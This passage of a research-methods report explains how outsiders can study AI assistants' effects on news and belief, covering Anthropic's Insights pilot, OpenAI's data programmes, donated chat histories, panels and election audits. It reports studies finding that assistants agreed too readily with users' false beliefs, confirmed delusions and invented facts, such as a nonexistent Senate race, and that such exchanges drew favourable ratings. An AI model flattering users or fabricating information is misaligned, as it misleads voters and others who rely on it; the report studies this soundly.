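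Google could hardly claim to have no click records. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that this covers ranking, query, click and view data. Rival companies may thus get records of clicks on Google before researchers do. However, these records may not show which searches had an Overview, and Google may have deleted the results of old experiments.

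The researcher also has to say how many searches she needs. Suppose that 10% of searches without Overviews lead to a click on a website, and she wants to be able to detect a fall to 9.5%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of searches needed in each group, or arm:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.10 and $p_2$ is 0.095. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.000025, or about 55,000 searches per arm.

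The formula assumes every search is independent, but one person's searches resemble each other, since some people click a lot and others rarely do. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of searches per user and ρ measures how similar one user's searches are, from 0 to 1. With 20 searches per user and a ρ of 0.05, an invented but reasonable value, the sample has to be 1.95 times as large.

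| Change to detect | Searches per arm, all independent | Searches per arm, 20 per user |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on any website fall from 10% to 6% | 700 | 1,400 |
| Clicks on any website fall from 10% to 9.5% | 55,000 | 108,000 |
| Clicks on news sites fall from 1% to 0.95% | 606,000 | 1.2 million |

The effect in the top row is about the size of the one Agarwal and Sen measured, which is why a study with volunteers could find it. Detecting small effects, or effects on news sites alone, takes far more searches than volunteers can easily supply. Measuring the effect on one country's small newspapers would take even more. Even 1.2 million searches per arm is a tiny sample of what Google handles, so the calculation helps to show that the request is proportionate.

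One extra field would greatly reduce the number of searches the researcher needs. Suppose that Overviews appear on 40% of searches and cut clicks on those by 12.5%, which lowers the overall click rate from 10% to 9.5%. The other 60% of searches are the same in both groups and only add noise. If Google recorded which searches in the group without Overviews would otherwise have had one, the researcher could compare just those searches with the ones that had Overviews. She would then need about 8,500 of these searches per arm, drawn from about 21,000 searches of all kinds instead of 55,000. This assumes that people click equally often on both kinds of search when there is no Overview. She can't know whether Google kept such a field, so she should describe what it does in her request and name a larger sample as the fallback.

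She should also ask for a log of changes to the feature. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily got Overviews on German politics, including several that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. By late October, Overviews had become rarer on political searches, and AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether its complaint had caused this. Without the dates of such changes, a researcher might see clicks on political news recover and conclude that readers had grown tired of the summaries.

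Google's most likely objection is that its experiments are trade secrets, and it would have to offer an alternative. It might propose weekly totals of searches and clicks for each country, which would reveal less about its product decisions. These totals could show that traffic to websites had fallen, but not how much of the fall was due to Overviews. A better compromise would be totals for each experimental group, with a measure of how much users differ from one another. That would be enough for the calculation above, and Google would not have to share any individual searches.

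## Studying assistants through the labs' own programmes

The DSA does not yet give researchers a right to access conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app, so outsiders can see those records only to the extent the companies allow.

AI companies share what they know about usage in three ways. They publish studies that their own staff design and run. They release aggregate datasets, which anyone can analyse but which contain only the categories the company chose to count. Occasionally, they let outside researchers write research questions and have them run on the company's records. Researchers studying elections need this third kind of access if the company's datasets don't count users' questions about elections.

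In 2026, Anthropic tried letting three outside groups study its usage data. It believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

### How Anthropic Insights works

All three groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude reads conversations and returns only grouped results. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described it under its former name in *Clio*. A study runs as follows:

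1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a set period.
2. The researcher writes a list of questions to ask about every conversation. Each question is called a facet. It can be open-ended ("what task is the user working on?"), multiple-choice or numeric.
3. Claude reads each conversation and answers each facet, with an instruction to leave out private information. Ordinary software handles simple facets, such as the number of messages.
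4. For multiple-choice and numeric facets, the tool counts the answers. For open-ended facets, it turns each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups similar answers into clusters.
5. Claude writes a title and a short description for each cluster, and the tool sorts small clusters under broader headings.
6. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

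The researcher receives the descriptions, the size of each cluster and tables that relate one facet to another, but never a conversation.

The minimum sizes protect users but also hide small subjects. Questions about one town's council election would probably disappear. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the privacy measures may also hide discussions of some public figures and organisations, which would be a serious gap in a study of politics. The tool also cannot find rare events, such as a single conversation in which an assistant persuades someone of something dangerous.

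To test the tool's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The tool sorted 94% of them into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the tool can tell a cooking question from a coding question, but much weaker evidence that Claude can judge a user's mood or the quality of an answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) tells researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for facets like these.

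### The terms of the pilot

The three partners were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic did not hold an open competition. It approached groups with expertise it lacked, and it already had relationships with all of them.

The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group proposed research questions and a list of facets, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt the facets to the tool. The groups tested the facets on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations whose users agreed to share them, and could then revise the facets once more. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the facets on its users' conversations. Its staff read every cluster before passing on the results, and the groups had about 60 days to analyse them and share a first draft.

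Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, and METR from about 250,000 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026 and came from users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. The pilot excluded business customers, and METR's sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic improve its models with their data.

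The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups were otherwise free to publish, including findings that might be inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described Insights.

Before sharing the results, Anthropic also edited or removed some of the open-ended clusters:

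| Group | Share of clusters edited or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic removed completely. In Stanford's results, the affected clusters were more than twice the average size, so a small share of clusters held a larger share of the conversations.

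Anthropic says it hid only descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, and left visible most of what they were trying to do. But the Stanford group (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. The difference would matter in a study of elections. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2024 policies banned using Claude for political campaigning or spreading election misinformation. If Anthropic removed every conversation that broke its rules, a researcher would lose the ones she most wanted to count. If Anthropic's own account is right, she would still see how many people had asked for such material.

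Anthropic has published the data each group received, after a privacy audit by Imperial College London. Anyone can reanalyse the results, but answering a question that the three groups didn't ask would need a new run.

### What the three groups found

The Stanford group has published the fullest results. Shao and colleagues applied 17 facets to 249,834 conversations to study what work people bring to Claude, who directs the work, and where it goes wrong.

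They sorted tasks by how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to reverse. Of the conversations they could assess, 44% were "consequential", for example because they affected other people or were difficult to undo, and another 12% were "high stakes". Legal and financial questions ranked highest. In its summary, Anthropic says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, which is too high because the 56% leaves out the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess. The share of all conversations is about 37%.

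People directed the work in 72% of conversations and left most of it to Claude in 18%. They reworked Claude's answers more often than they used them word for word. The share who used the output unchanged fell as tasks became more important, from 21% on the least important to 13% on the most important. Claude did some teaching in 67% of the conversations assessed for it. Some friction, such as a misunderstanding, occurred in 49.7% of all conversations, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those.

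The engagement findings come closest to an epistemic effect, since they concern how people check what an assistant tells them. In 21% of conversations about high-stakes tasks, users mainly asked for explanations or more detail. This is mildly reassuring, but asking Claude to explain its answer is a weak check if the answer is wrong. Better checks, such as searching the web or calling a lawyer, happen outside the chat and do not appear in Anthropic's records.

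The Oxford group studied how people feel while they use Claude. Its early results link warmth from Claude with positive feelings in users, refusals and disagreement from Claude with pushback from users, and eccentric behaviour from Claude with intellectual engagement in users. The relations among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of web browsing. Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same text, so a friendly exchange may lead it to rate both highly even when the user is only being polite.

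METR is estimating how much time coding agents save by comparing Claude's guess at how long a task would have taken without AI with the time the task actually took. It has preliminarily found that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR tested Claude's guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. The guesses would still correlate with the true times if they were consistently twice as long, so the correlation supports the comparison between models better than it supports any absolute figure for hours saved.

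None of the three studies measured what users believe, whether their beliefs changed, or how they use Claude for news. The published terms would not have stopped the partners from asking how many people discuss the news with Claude, but they chose other subjects. Beliefs are harder to measure, because a facet can record that a user wrote "I had no idea", but the pilot had no survey of what that person thought a month later.

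### How wording produced misleading categories

Insights depends on Claude's judgement, so the wording of a facet can change the result. The most common problem is a facet that requires an answer the conversation can't support. In Anthropic's example, a facet covers users' attitudes to running. Claude will assign everyone an attitude, and might decide that a person who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because people read sitting down.

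Facets designed to find harm are especially risky. If a facet's question is what Claude did wrong and "nothing" is not an option, every conversation ends up in a cluster that describes a fault. The tool's instructions make this worse by telling Claude to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic warns that agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A researcher who asked how Claude misleads people about politics could easily get an alarming list of clusters from mostly harmless conversations.

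In Oxford's case, Anthropic removed a whole facet because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. It couldn't confirm this because nobody reads the conversations behind a cluster, including Anthropic's own researchers when they use Insights for research. Outsiders would have no way to check the decision either.

Anthropic's staff usually rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to test their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data.

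The testing was also thin. For each facet, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the group then rewrote the facets until the model matched every hand label. Because they tuned the wording on the same ten conversations they tested it on, the perfect score shows little about how the model would do on new ones. Even without the tuning, a classifier that was wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right in about 6% of tries.

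They next ran the facets on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, which showed whether the answers were spread across the categories but not whether they were correct. The model tended to choose the middle value on some five-point scales, so the group changed those scales to six points, which have no middle value.

Open-ended clusters are also unsuitable for counting. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice facets for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for seeing what each category contains. Most of Stanford's main percentages come from fixed categories, so they are more trustworthy than the size of any one cluster.

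Anthropic describes the pilot as slow by its own standards and demanding of staff time. Staff had to prepare each study, review it for legal and privacy problems, and read every cluster by hand. Computing was not the obstacle, since Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81 in 2024. At that price a run on 250,000 would cost about $122, although long lists of facets would raise it. The early results appeared in August, about six months after the partnerships began, when Oxford and METR had not yet finished their papers.

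Researchers waiting for vetted access under the DSA would probably consider that fast. But the DSA route, once it works, will be open to anyone who meets its conditions, whereas Anthropic has not yet decided how many studies it can support and is collecting expressions of interest through a form. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will make small topics even harder to see.

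### Counting election questions with Insights

Insights could supply the mix of election questions that real users ask, which outsiders need to calculate an overall error rate from their own tests of Claude.

A multiple-choice facet could sort conversations into polling hours, postal ballots, registration, candidates, other election questions, and none of these. The last option is essential because most conversations will have nothing to do with elections. Anthropic made a similar selection before the 2024 US election, when it used Claude to pick out conversations about American politics and voting and ran the tool on them to look for misuse. Tamkin and colleagues report that many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system, and that most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was campaign work that broke its rules. They don't report how often people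 asked each kind of question.

A sample of 250,000 conversations should be large enough. If 0.5% of them concern an election, that gives 1,250, and if 10% of those are about postal ballots, the margin of error on the 10% is about 1.7 percentage points. If Claude has the invented error rates from earlier, 5% for polling hours and 30% for postal ballots, and its error rate on all other election questions is also 5%, then its overall error rate on election questions is 7.5%, plus or minus about 0.4 points.

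Mistakes in Claude's sorting would distort the estimate more. If Claude labelled 5% of the other election questions as questions about postal ballots, the apparent share would rise from 10% to 14.5%, and the estimated error rate from 7.5% to 8.6%. That would still be much better than an estimate made without knowing the mix of questions.

The researcher should take the questions from Insights and check the answers herself against official notices. If Insights graded the answers too, Claude would be checking its own work, and it might well accept a wrong deadline it had given a voter. She would also need a separate source for ChatGPT, whose users may ask different things.

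### What OpenAI and others offer

OpenAI opened its Economic Research Exchange on 8 June 2026. Researchers had until 5 July to apply, and OpenAI promised decisions by 31 July. The terms in its request for proposals (OpenAI, 2026) differ from Anthropic's in several ways.

| | Anthropic's pilot | OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | By invitation; three groups Anthropic already knew | Open call; preference for researchers with a record in the field or unique data of their own |
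| Subject | Set by each group | Economic effects of AI; proposals judged on their relevance to OpenAI's priorities |
| Funding | Anthropic paid for the runs and, where needed, for trials on WildChat | $25,000 grant, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant or contractor |
| Data | Aggregate results from Insights, later published | Approved product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement; no conversations |
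| Who does the analysis | Anthropic runs the facets; the group interprets the results | The researcher or her assistant |
| Publication | Free, apart from four grounds for review | Coordinated with OpenAI through an agreed review |

The funding makes OpenAI's programme more practical for researchers without a large grant, and the open call is fairer to those without contacts at the company. Researchers who do the analysis themselves could also correct a badly designed measure without asking the company to start again. According to OpenAI's application page, applicants may have to be interviewed, and the person who would do the analysis may have to take part in a technical screening.

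The publication terms are looser on paper but could be stricter in practice. OpenAI promises researchers independence in design and analysis, but coordinates publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". It could claim that almost any unwelcome finding needs more context. Researchers must also share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists, so the company will usually know the results well before the public does.

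Subject matter is a bigger limitation for anyone studying the information ecosystem. OpenAI's list of questions covers jobs, employers, schools, small businesses and the value of AI, but not news, elections or trust. The two questions closest to epistemic effects are one about household welfare, which mentions decision-making and navigating health care, and one about how AI changes scientific research. OpenAI has named 14 researchers or teams in the first group, from universities including Chicago, Yale and Berkeley. Their projects run for two to twelve months, so the first results should appear around the end of 2026.

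OpenAI also publishes Signals, aggregate data about ChatGPT that it plans to update every quarter. The October 2026 edition covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on plans for individuals, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). It shows what share of messages concerned each broad topic, how much use was for work, how countries rank by usage per person, and how topics differ by age. It also sorts messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". Anyone may reuse the data with attribution, according to *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

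Signals, like Insights, relies on automated sorting. According to OpenAI's (2026) report, Signals leaves out small groups and adds a little random noise to the statistics, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can identify an individual from them. It excludes users who say they are under 18 and users who have opted out of training, so it can't show what teenagers ask.

Outsiders can use Signals to see whether people are turning to ChatGPT for information more often, but the published topics are too broad to show whether that information was about the news. A researcher who wanted to know how many people asked ChatGPT about an election would have to persuade OpenAI to count them, or wait for vetted access.

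Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have a comparable programme for Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI, though Microsoft researchers published an in-house analysis of Copilot conversations in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI promised 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT, but a free account does not show researchers how other people use it. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that the offer is mainly for mathematics and science, and that people who study AI itself have been asking for model weights and training data.

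### What in-house studies show about information and belief

The largest published study of ChatGPT use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), came from OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic. They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages so that it could interpret messages such as "10 more". They tested their categories against human judgements on WildChat, as Anthropic's partners did.

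"Seeking Information" grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues call this use a very close substitute for web search. Total messages also rose, from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 63 million information-seeking messages a day at the start and 630 million at the end, a tenfold rise. This multiple is approximate because the shares and totals come from slightly different dates.

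That is useful evidence about exposure that outsiders could not have produced from web traffic or surveys. But the category also includes shopping and recipes, and the study did not test whether ChatGPT's answers were correct. A news organisation could not use the study to work out how many readers it had lost.

Anthropic has come closer to measuring beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS.

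A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of harm. For "reality distortion potential", the measure closest to belief, a mild case might be a mistaken statistic that Claude left uncorrected, while in a severe case Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information.

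Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with Claude's rate and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. They expect rates to differ considerably between companies, so this figure is best read as an illustration of scale.

The rate also depends on the classifier, whose ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. False alarms also matter when the thing being counted is so rare, as they do for AI-text detectors. If the whole process wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The first filter makes such errors less likely, because two models would have to misjudge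 the same conversation. It also misses about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, which lowers the estimate. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. The society and culture figure is the most relevant to public debate, but it includes conversations in which people asked Claude for moral verdicts as well as those in which they may have formed false beliefs.

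The study also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, such as telling Claude that it had opened their eyes or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users showed no regret, as one would expect if they still held the belief. Sharma and colleagues regard the figure as a probable lower bound, because most people never report back to a chatbot on what they came to believe. The transcripts also can't show what users would have believed without Claude, since someone who arrives with a conspiracy theory might have found support for it elsewhere.

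The distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, or expressing confidence about things it could not know, such as what another person was feeling. Outright invention was less common. Tests that put neutral factual questions to an assistant would miss most of this, so detecting it requires test questions in which the user states a false belief and asks for confirmation. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, so others can apply the same ratings to conversations with other assistants.

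In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average, and so did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. User satisfaction is therefore not a reliable sign that people are well informed. In the same sample, these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is uncertain. The people who leave ratings may have changed, for example, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

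Neither company has combined this kind of analysis with a survey of what people know about public affairs, though both have built most of the tools to do so. *How People Use ChatGPT* linked messages to the jobs and education of about 130,000 users in a data clean room, a system that runs only approved queries across two datasets and lets neither side see the other's records. The clean room returned no results for groups of fewer than 100 people. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that it had linked a survey of its users to their Claude use through its privacy-preserving system. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks in the next year, and were the most optimistic about their work.

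Researchers could give the same people a current events quiz twice and use the same link to relate their scores to whether they had asked Claude or ChatGPT about those events in between. The company would return only group averages. A researcher who already runs a survey panel might be able to propose this to OpenAI, which prefers applicants with unique data, if she presented it as a study of how households make decisions. She would still have to convince OpenAI's economists that the question falls within their research.

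## Collecting data without the company's help

Researchers who can't get a company's records can still collect data from the people who use an assistant, from the assistant itself, or from the websites it draws on. They can do this even for services the DSA doesn't cover, such as Claude and the Gemini app. The resulting datasets are small compared with the company's own records, and most take money or labour to collect.

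### Donated chat histories

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. ChatGPT's export function lets users, including those outside the EU, download a file of their whole conversation history with the time of each message. In a data donation study, users request this file and pass it to researchers.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants followed instructions for requesting their data, uploaded the conversations to a website the team built, and filled in a survey. The team paid $2 for the survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 more for optional files, a total of $2,100 to $3,600 before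 Prolific's fees. It received 138,000 conversations, dated December 2022 to January 2026.

Histories this long show how use changes. ChatGPT often ends a reply with a question or suggestion, which can influence what people read about next. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether users took these up. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6%. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% before GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT to almost 50% afterwards.

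Longer conversations may explain part of that rise. If users follow a suggestion in 10% of exchanges, a conversation with two exchanges has a 19% chance of including a followed suggestion, and a conversation with six has a 47% chance. The labels are also rough, since GPT-4o matched human judgement on only 75% of the exchanges in a small test.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used the same export in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their paper has the same main title as OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks, and collected 202,590 conversations. A script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

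They first sorted the conversations into OpenAI's topics and got results close to the company's global figures, with information seeking at 22%. Then they used an algorithm to group similar conversations without fixed categories. Current affairs was the second-largest topic in Nigeria, at 7% of conversations, which is not visible in OpenAI's broad categories. Researchers who hold the conversations can sort them again whenever they have a new question.

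Complete histories also help to separate changes in people's habits from changes in who uses ChatGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three. The share of conversations in which these users asked for information or advice fell by 10.6 percentage points, while the share in which they expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7. New users can't have caused this change, but labelling errors may have exaggerated it. In a check against 194 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model used for labelling found 78% of the expressive ones, but only 35% of those it labelled expressive were correct. Most of the mislabelled ones were requests for information or help with a task. By the end of the study, the model labelled about a fifth of conversations expressive, and correcting for both errors would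 cut that to about 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78).

Donated files include ChatGPT's answers, so a researcher could check them against official notices and find out how often real users got wrong information about voting. Collecting enough relevant conversations is difficult. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged about 0.65 conversations a day, and 149 of them were American. If ChatGPT users ask about elections as often as Claude users do, those 149 donors would have had about 96 conversations on Election Day, five of them about elections or voting. Collecting 1,000 such conversations from that day would take about 31,000 American donors.

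Donation is better suited to linking beliefs with exposure, since donors could take a current events quiz repeatedly without any company matching their scores to their conversations. Karnam and colleagues have already surveyed participants on how they preferred to find information, and 60% chose AI tools over search engines. The participants were heavy ChatGPT users, so the figure is weak evidence about the public.

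### Panels

Panel companies recruit people who agree to have their online activity recorded, then sell the data to researchers. Researchers don't have to find or instruct participants, and they can often follow the same people for months. But they depend on the company's recruitment and software, and they may not be able to afford a large sample.

Browsing panels record which pages people visit and in what order. The study of 900 US adults that found very few clicks on the sources in AI Overviews used such a panel. A panel can track someone from Google to ChatGPT to a newspaper's website, while each company's own logs would show only some of those visits. But a record of visits doesn't include ChatGPT's answers unless the software also saves the text on the page.

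Small panels are unsuitable for studying uncommon behaviour. If 2% of 900 panellists went from an assistant to a local newspaper in a given month, the estimate would rest on 18 people. Adding more months would mostly provide more data on the same few people.

Some companies also collect chat histories. One of them, Measure Protocol, pays volunteers to share their conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used its data in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*. The data included more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 US users between July and October 2025. This was far more people than Karnam and colleagues had, but only four months of each person's history.

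Wang and colleagues searched 84,600 conversations about money and health for places where users repeated a request or asked for clarification. These are signs that the user did not understand an answer, so they are useful evidence of an epistemic effect. Longer answers were not always harder to follow. Short answers with more varied vocabulary were followed by fewer repeated requests, but this difference shrank as answers got longer. The method misses users who misunderstood an answer and left satisfied, and they are the most likely to act on the mistake.

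The panel also let outside researchers study Gemini use, but only about 3,000 of the 84,600 conversations were with Gemini, too few for detailed comparisons with ChatGPT.

### Public chat collections

Researchers can download some collections of conversations for free. The best known is WildChat, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers used to test their categories. Its creators collected the conversations by running a free chatbot that sent users' messages to OpenAI's models. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish through a browser extension, so, like shared links, it is biased towards striking exchanges.

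Karnam and colleagues compared their own donated data with WildChat. They also compared it with a random sample of 300 WildChat "power users", drawn from the 837 of its 2.6 million users who met the same minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days.

| | WildChat, all users | WildChat, 300 power users | Donated ChatGPT histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,641,054 | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations | 4,743,336 | 125,495 | 138,231 |
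| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average time between first and last use | 2 days | 333 days | 714 days |

About 95% of WildChat's users had a single conversation, so the collection can't show how a person's use develops. Even its power users had much shorter conversations than the donors. They may have kept them short because they knew others would read them, or they may have used the free chatbot for quick tasks and had their longer conversations elsewhere. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella add that public collections overrepresent technical users, who are more likely to find and use an unusual interface.

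WildChat is a poor source for estimating how many people ask assistants about politics, but a good source of realistic questions. A researcher preparing an election test could search it for messages about voting and copy their natural wording, which tidy test sets lack. She can also publish her examples, which she couldn't do with private chat histories.

### Audits with fixed questions

In an audit, the researcher writes a set of questions, finds the correct answers in official sources, sends each question to each assistant, and marks the replies by fixed rules. She should ask each question several times, because an assistant can give different answers to the same question. Sending questions is cheap, and most of the cost is the labour of finding the correct answers and marking the replies.

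Several groups published audits before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For *The Washington Post*'s *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test by Forum AI. The States United Democracy Center, which works on US elections, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions.

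| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul and Duncan | More than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots | Guides failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 news questions, some about elections | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error; 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |
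| States United Democracy Center | ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions | They directed voters to the state's official election website less than half the time |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't show which assistant is best or whether assistants have improved. Forum AI's two figures come from the same answers but differ by more than 50 points, because an answer can be factually correct and still fail for citing a poor source. For a voter who wants to know when the polls close, the 36% figure matters most. The omissions in the *Post*'s guides are a different kind of failure, and probably less harmful than the Missouri Senate race that ChatGPT invented.

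Schaul and Duncan covered every county, so their average also describes places better than voters. The US has about 3,100 counties, and roughly half the population lives in the largest 150. If chatbots failed on 60% of guides for small counties and 20% for the largest 150, the failure rate would be 58% across counties but 40% across people. These rates are invented, but chatbots may well do worse in places with little web coverage. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each guide by the number of voters in its county.

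The *Post*'s test also found that errors often came from websites with wrong information that appeared to be AI-generated. Researchers can use web archives to find out how many such pages exist, and audits to find out when an assistant uses one to answer a question. AI-written pages can therefore mislead people who never visit them, and studies that count page views would miss this exposure.

An audit shows how an AI assistant behaves at one moment, but companies can change an assistant at any time. Researchers at MIT dealt with this by repeating the same test through the 2024 presidential campaign. Fortune (2025) reports that they put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses. They found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, which a single audit would have missed.

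An audit's results also depend on which questions the researcher chooses. Anthropic's figures on the midterms show that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide how to vote. An audit of polling hours and deadlines misses these requests. There is no official answer to which judge to choose, but a researcher can check each factual claim in the reply and test whether the advice changes when the user mentions a party. She should also test more than one language. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) covers gaps between languages in its evaluation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.

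### The app and the developer interface

A researcher can type questions into an assistant's app or send them through the developer interface, the paid connection other companies use to build products on the same model. The interface makes it easy to send thousands of questions automatically, but it doesn't include everything the company adds to its own app.

Those additions were considerable during the midterms. In an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now used data on registration, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic also drew on Democracy Works and showed banners. A test through the developer interface could miss both features and make the assistants look less reliable than they were for ordinary users.

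Web search probably makes the largest difference between an app's answers and those from the developer interface. In Anthropic's tests with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Researchers who use the developer interface normally have to turn on search themselves. If Claude got 5% of election questions wrong when it searched and 40% when it relied on its training, an app that searched 92% of the time would get 7.8% wrong, while a test without search would show a 40% error rate.

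A company may have a point when it objects to a test run through the developer interface instead of its app, but the test still shows how the model might behave in other companies' chatbots and websites, which use that interface. To find out whether the difference matters, a researcher can send the same questions to both on the same day. Suppose that, of 300 questions, 30 are answered wrongly only through the developer interface and 10 only in the app. The gap in error rates is 6.7 percentage points, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The researcher can then run the large test through the developer interface and report the gap beside the result.

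Neither route solves the problem that most audits test chatbots one question at a time. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Chatbots Accommodate* that audits with prepared prompts miss how chatbots behave over long conversations. They studied companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support. After removing unsuitable transcripts, they had 145 donated by Character.AI and Replika users. They added 386 from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

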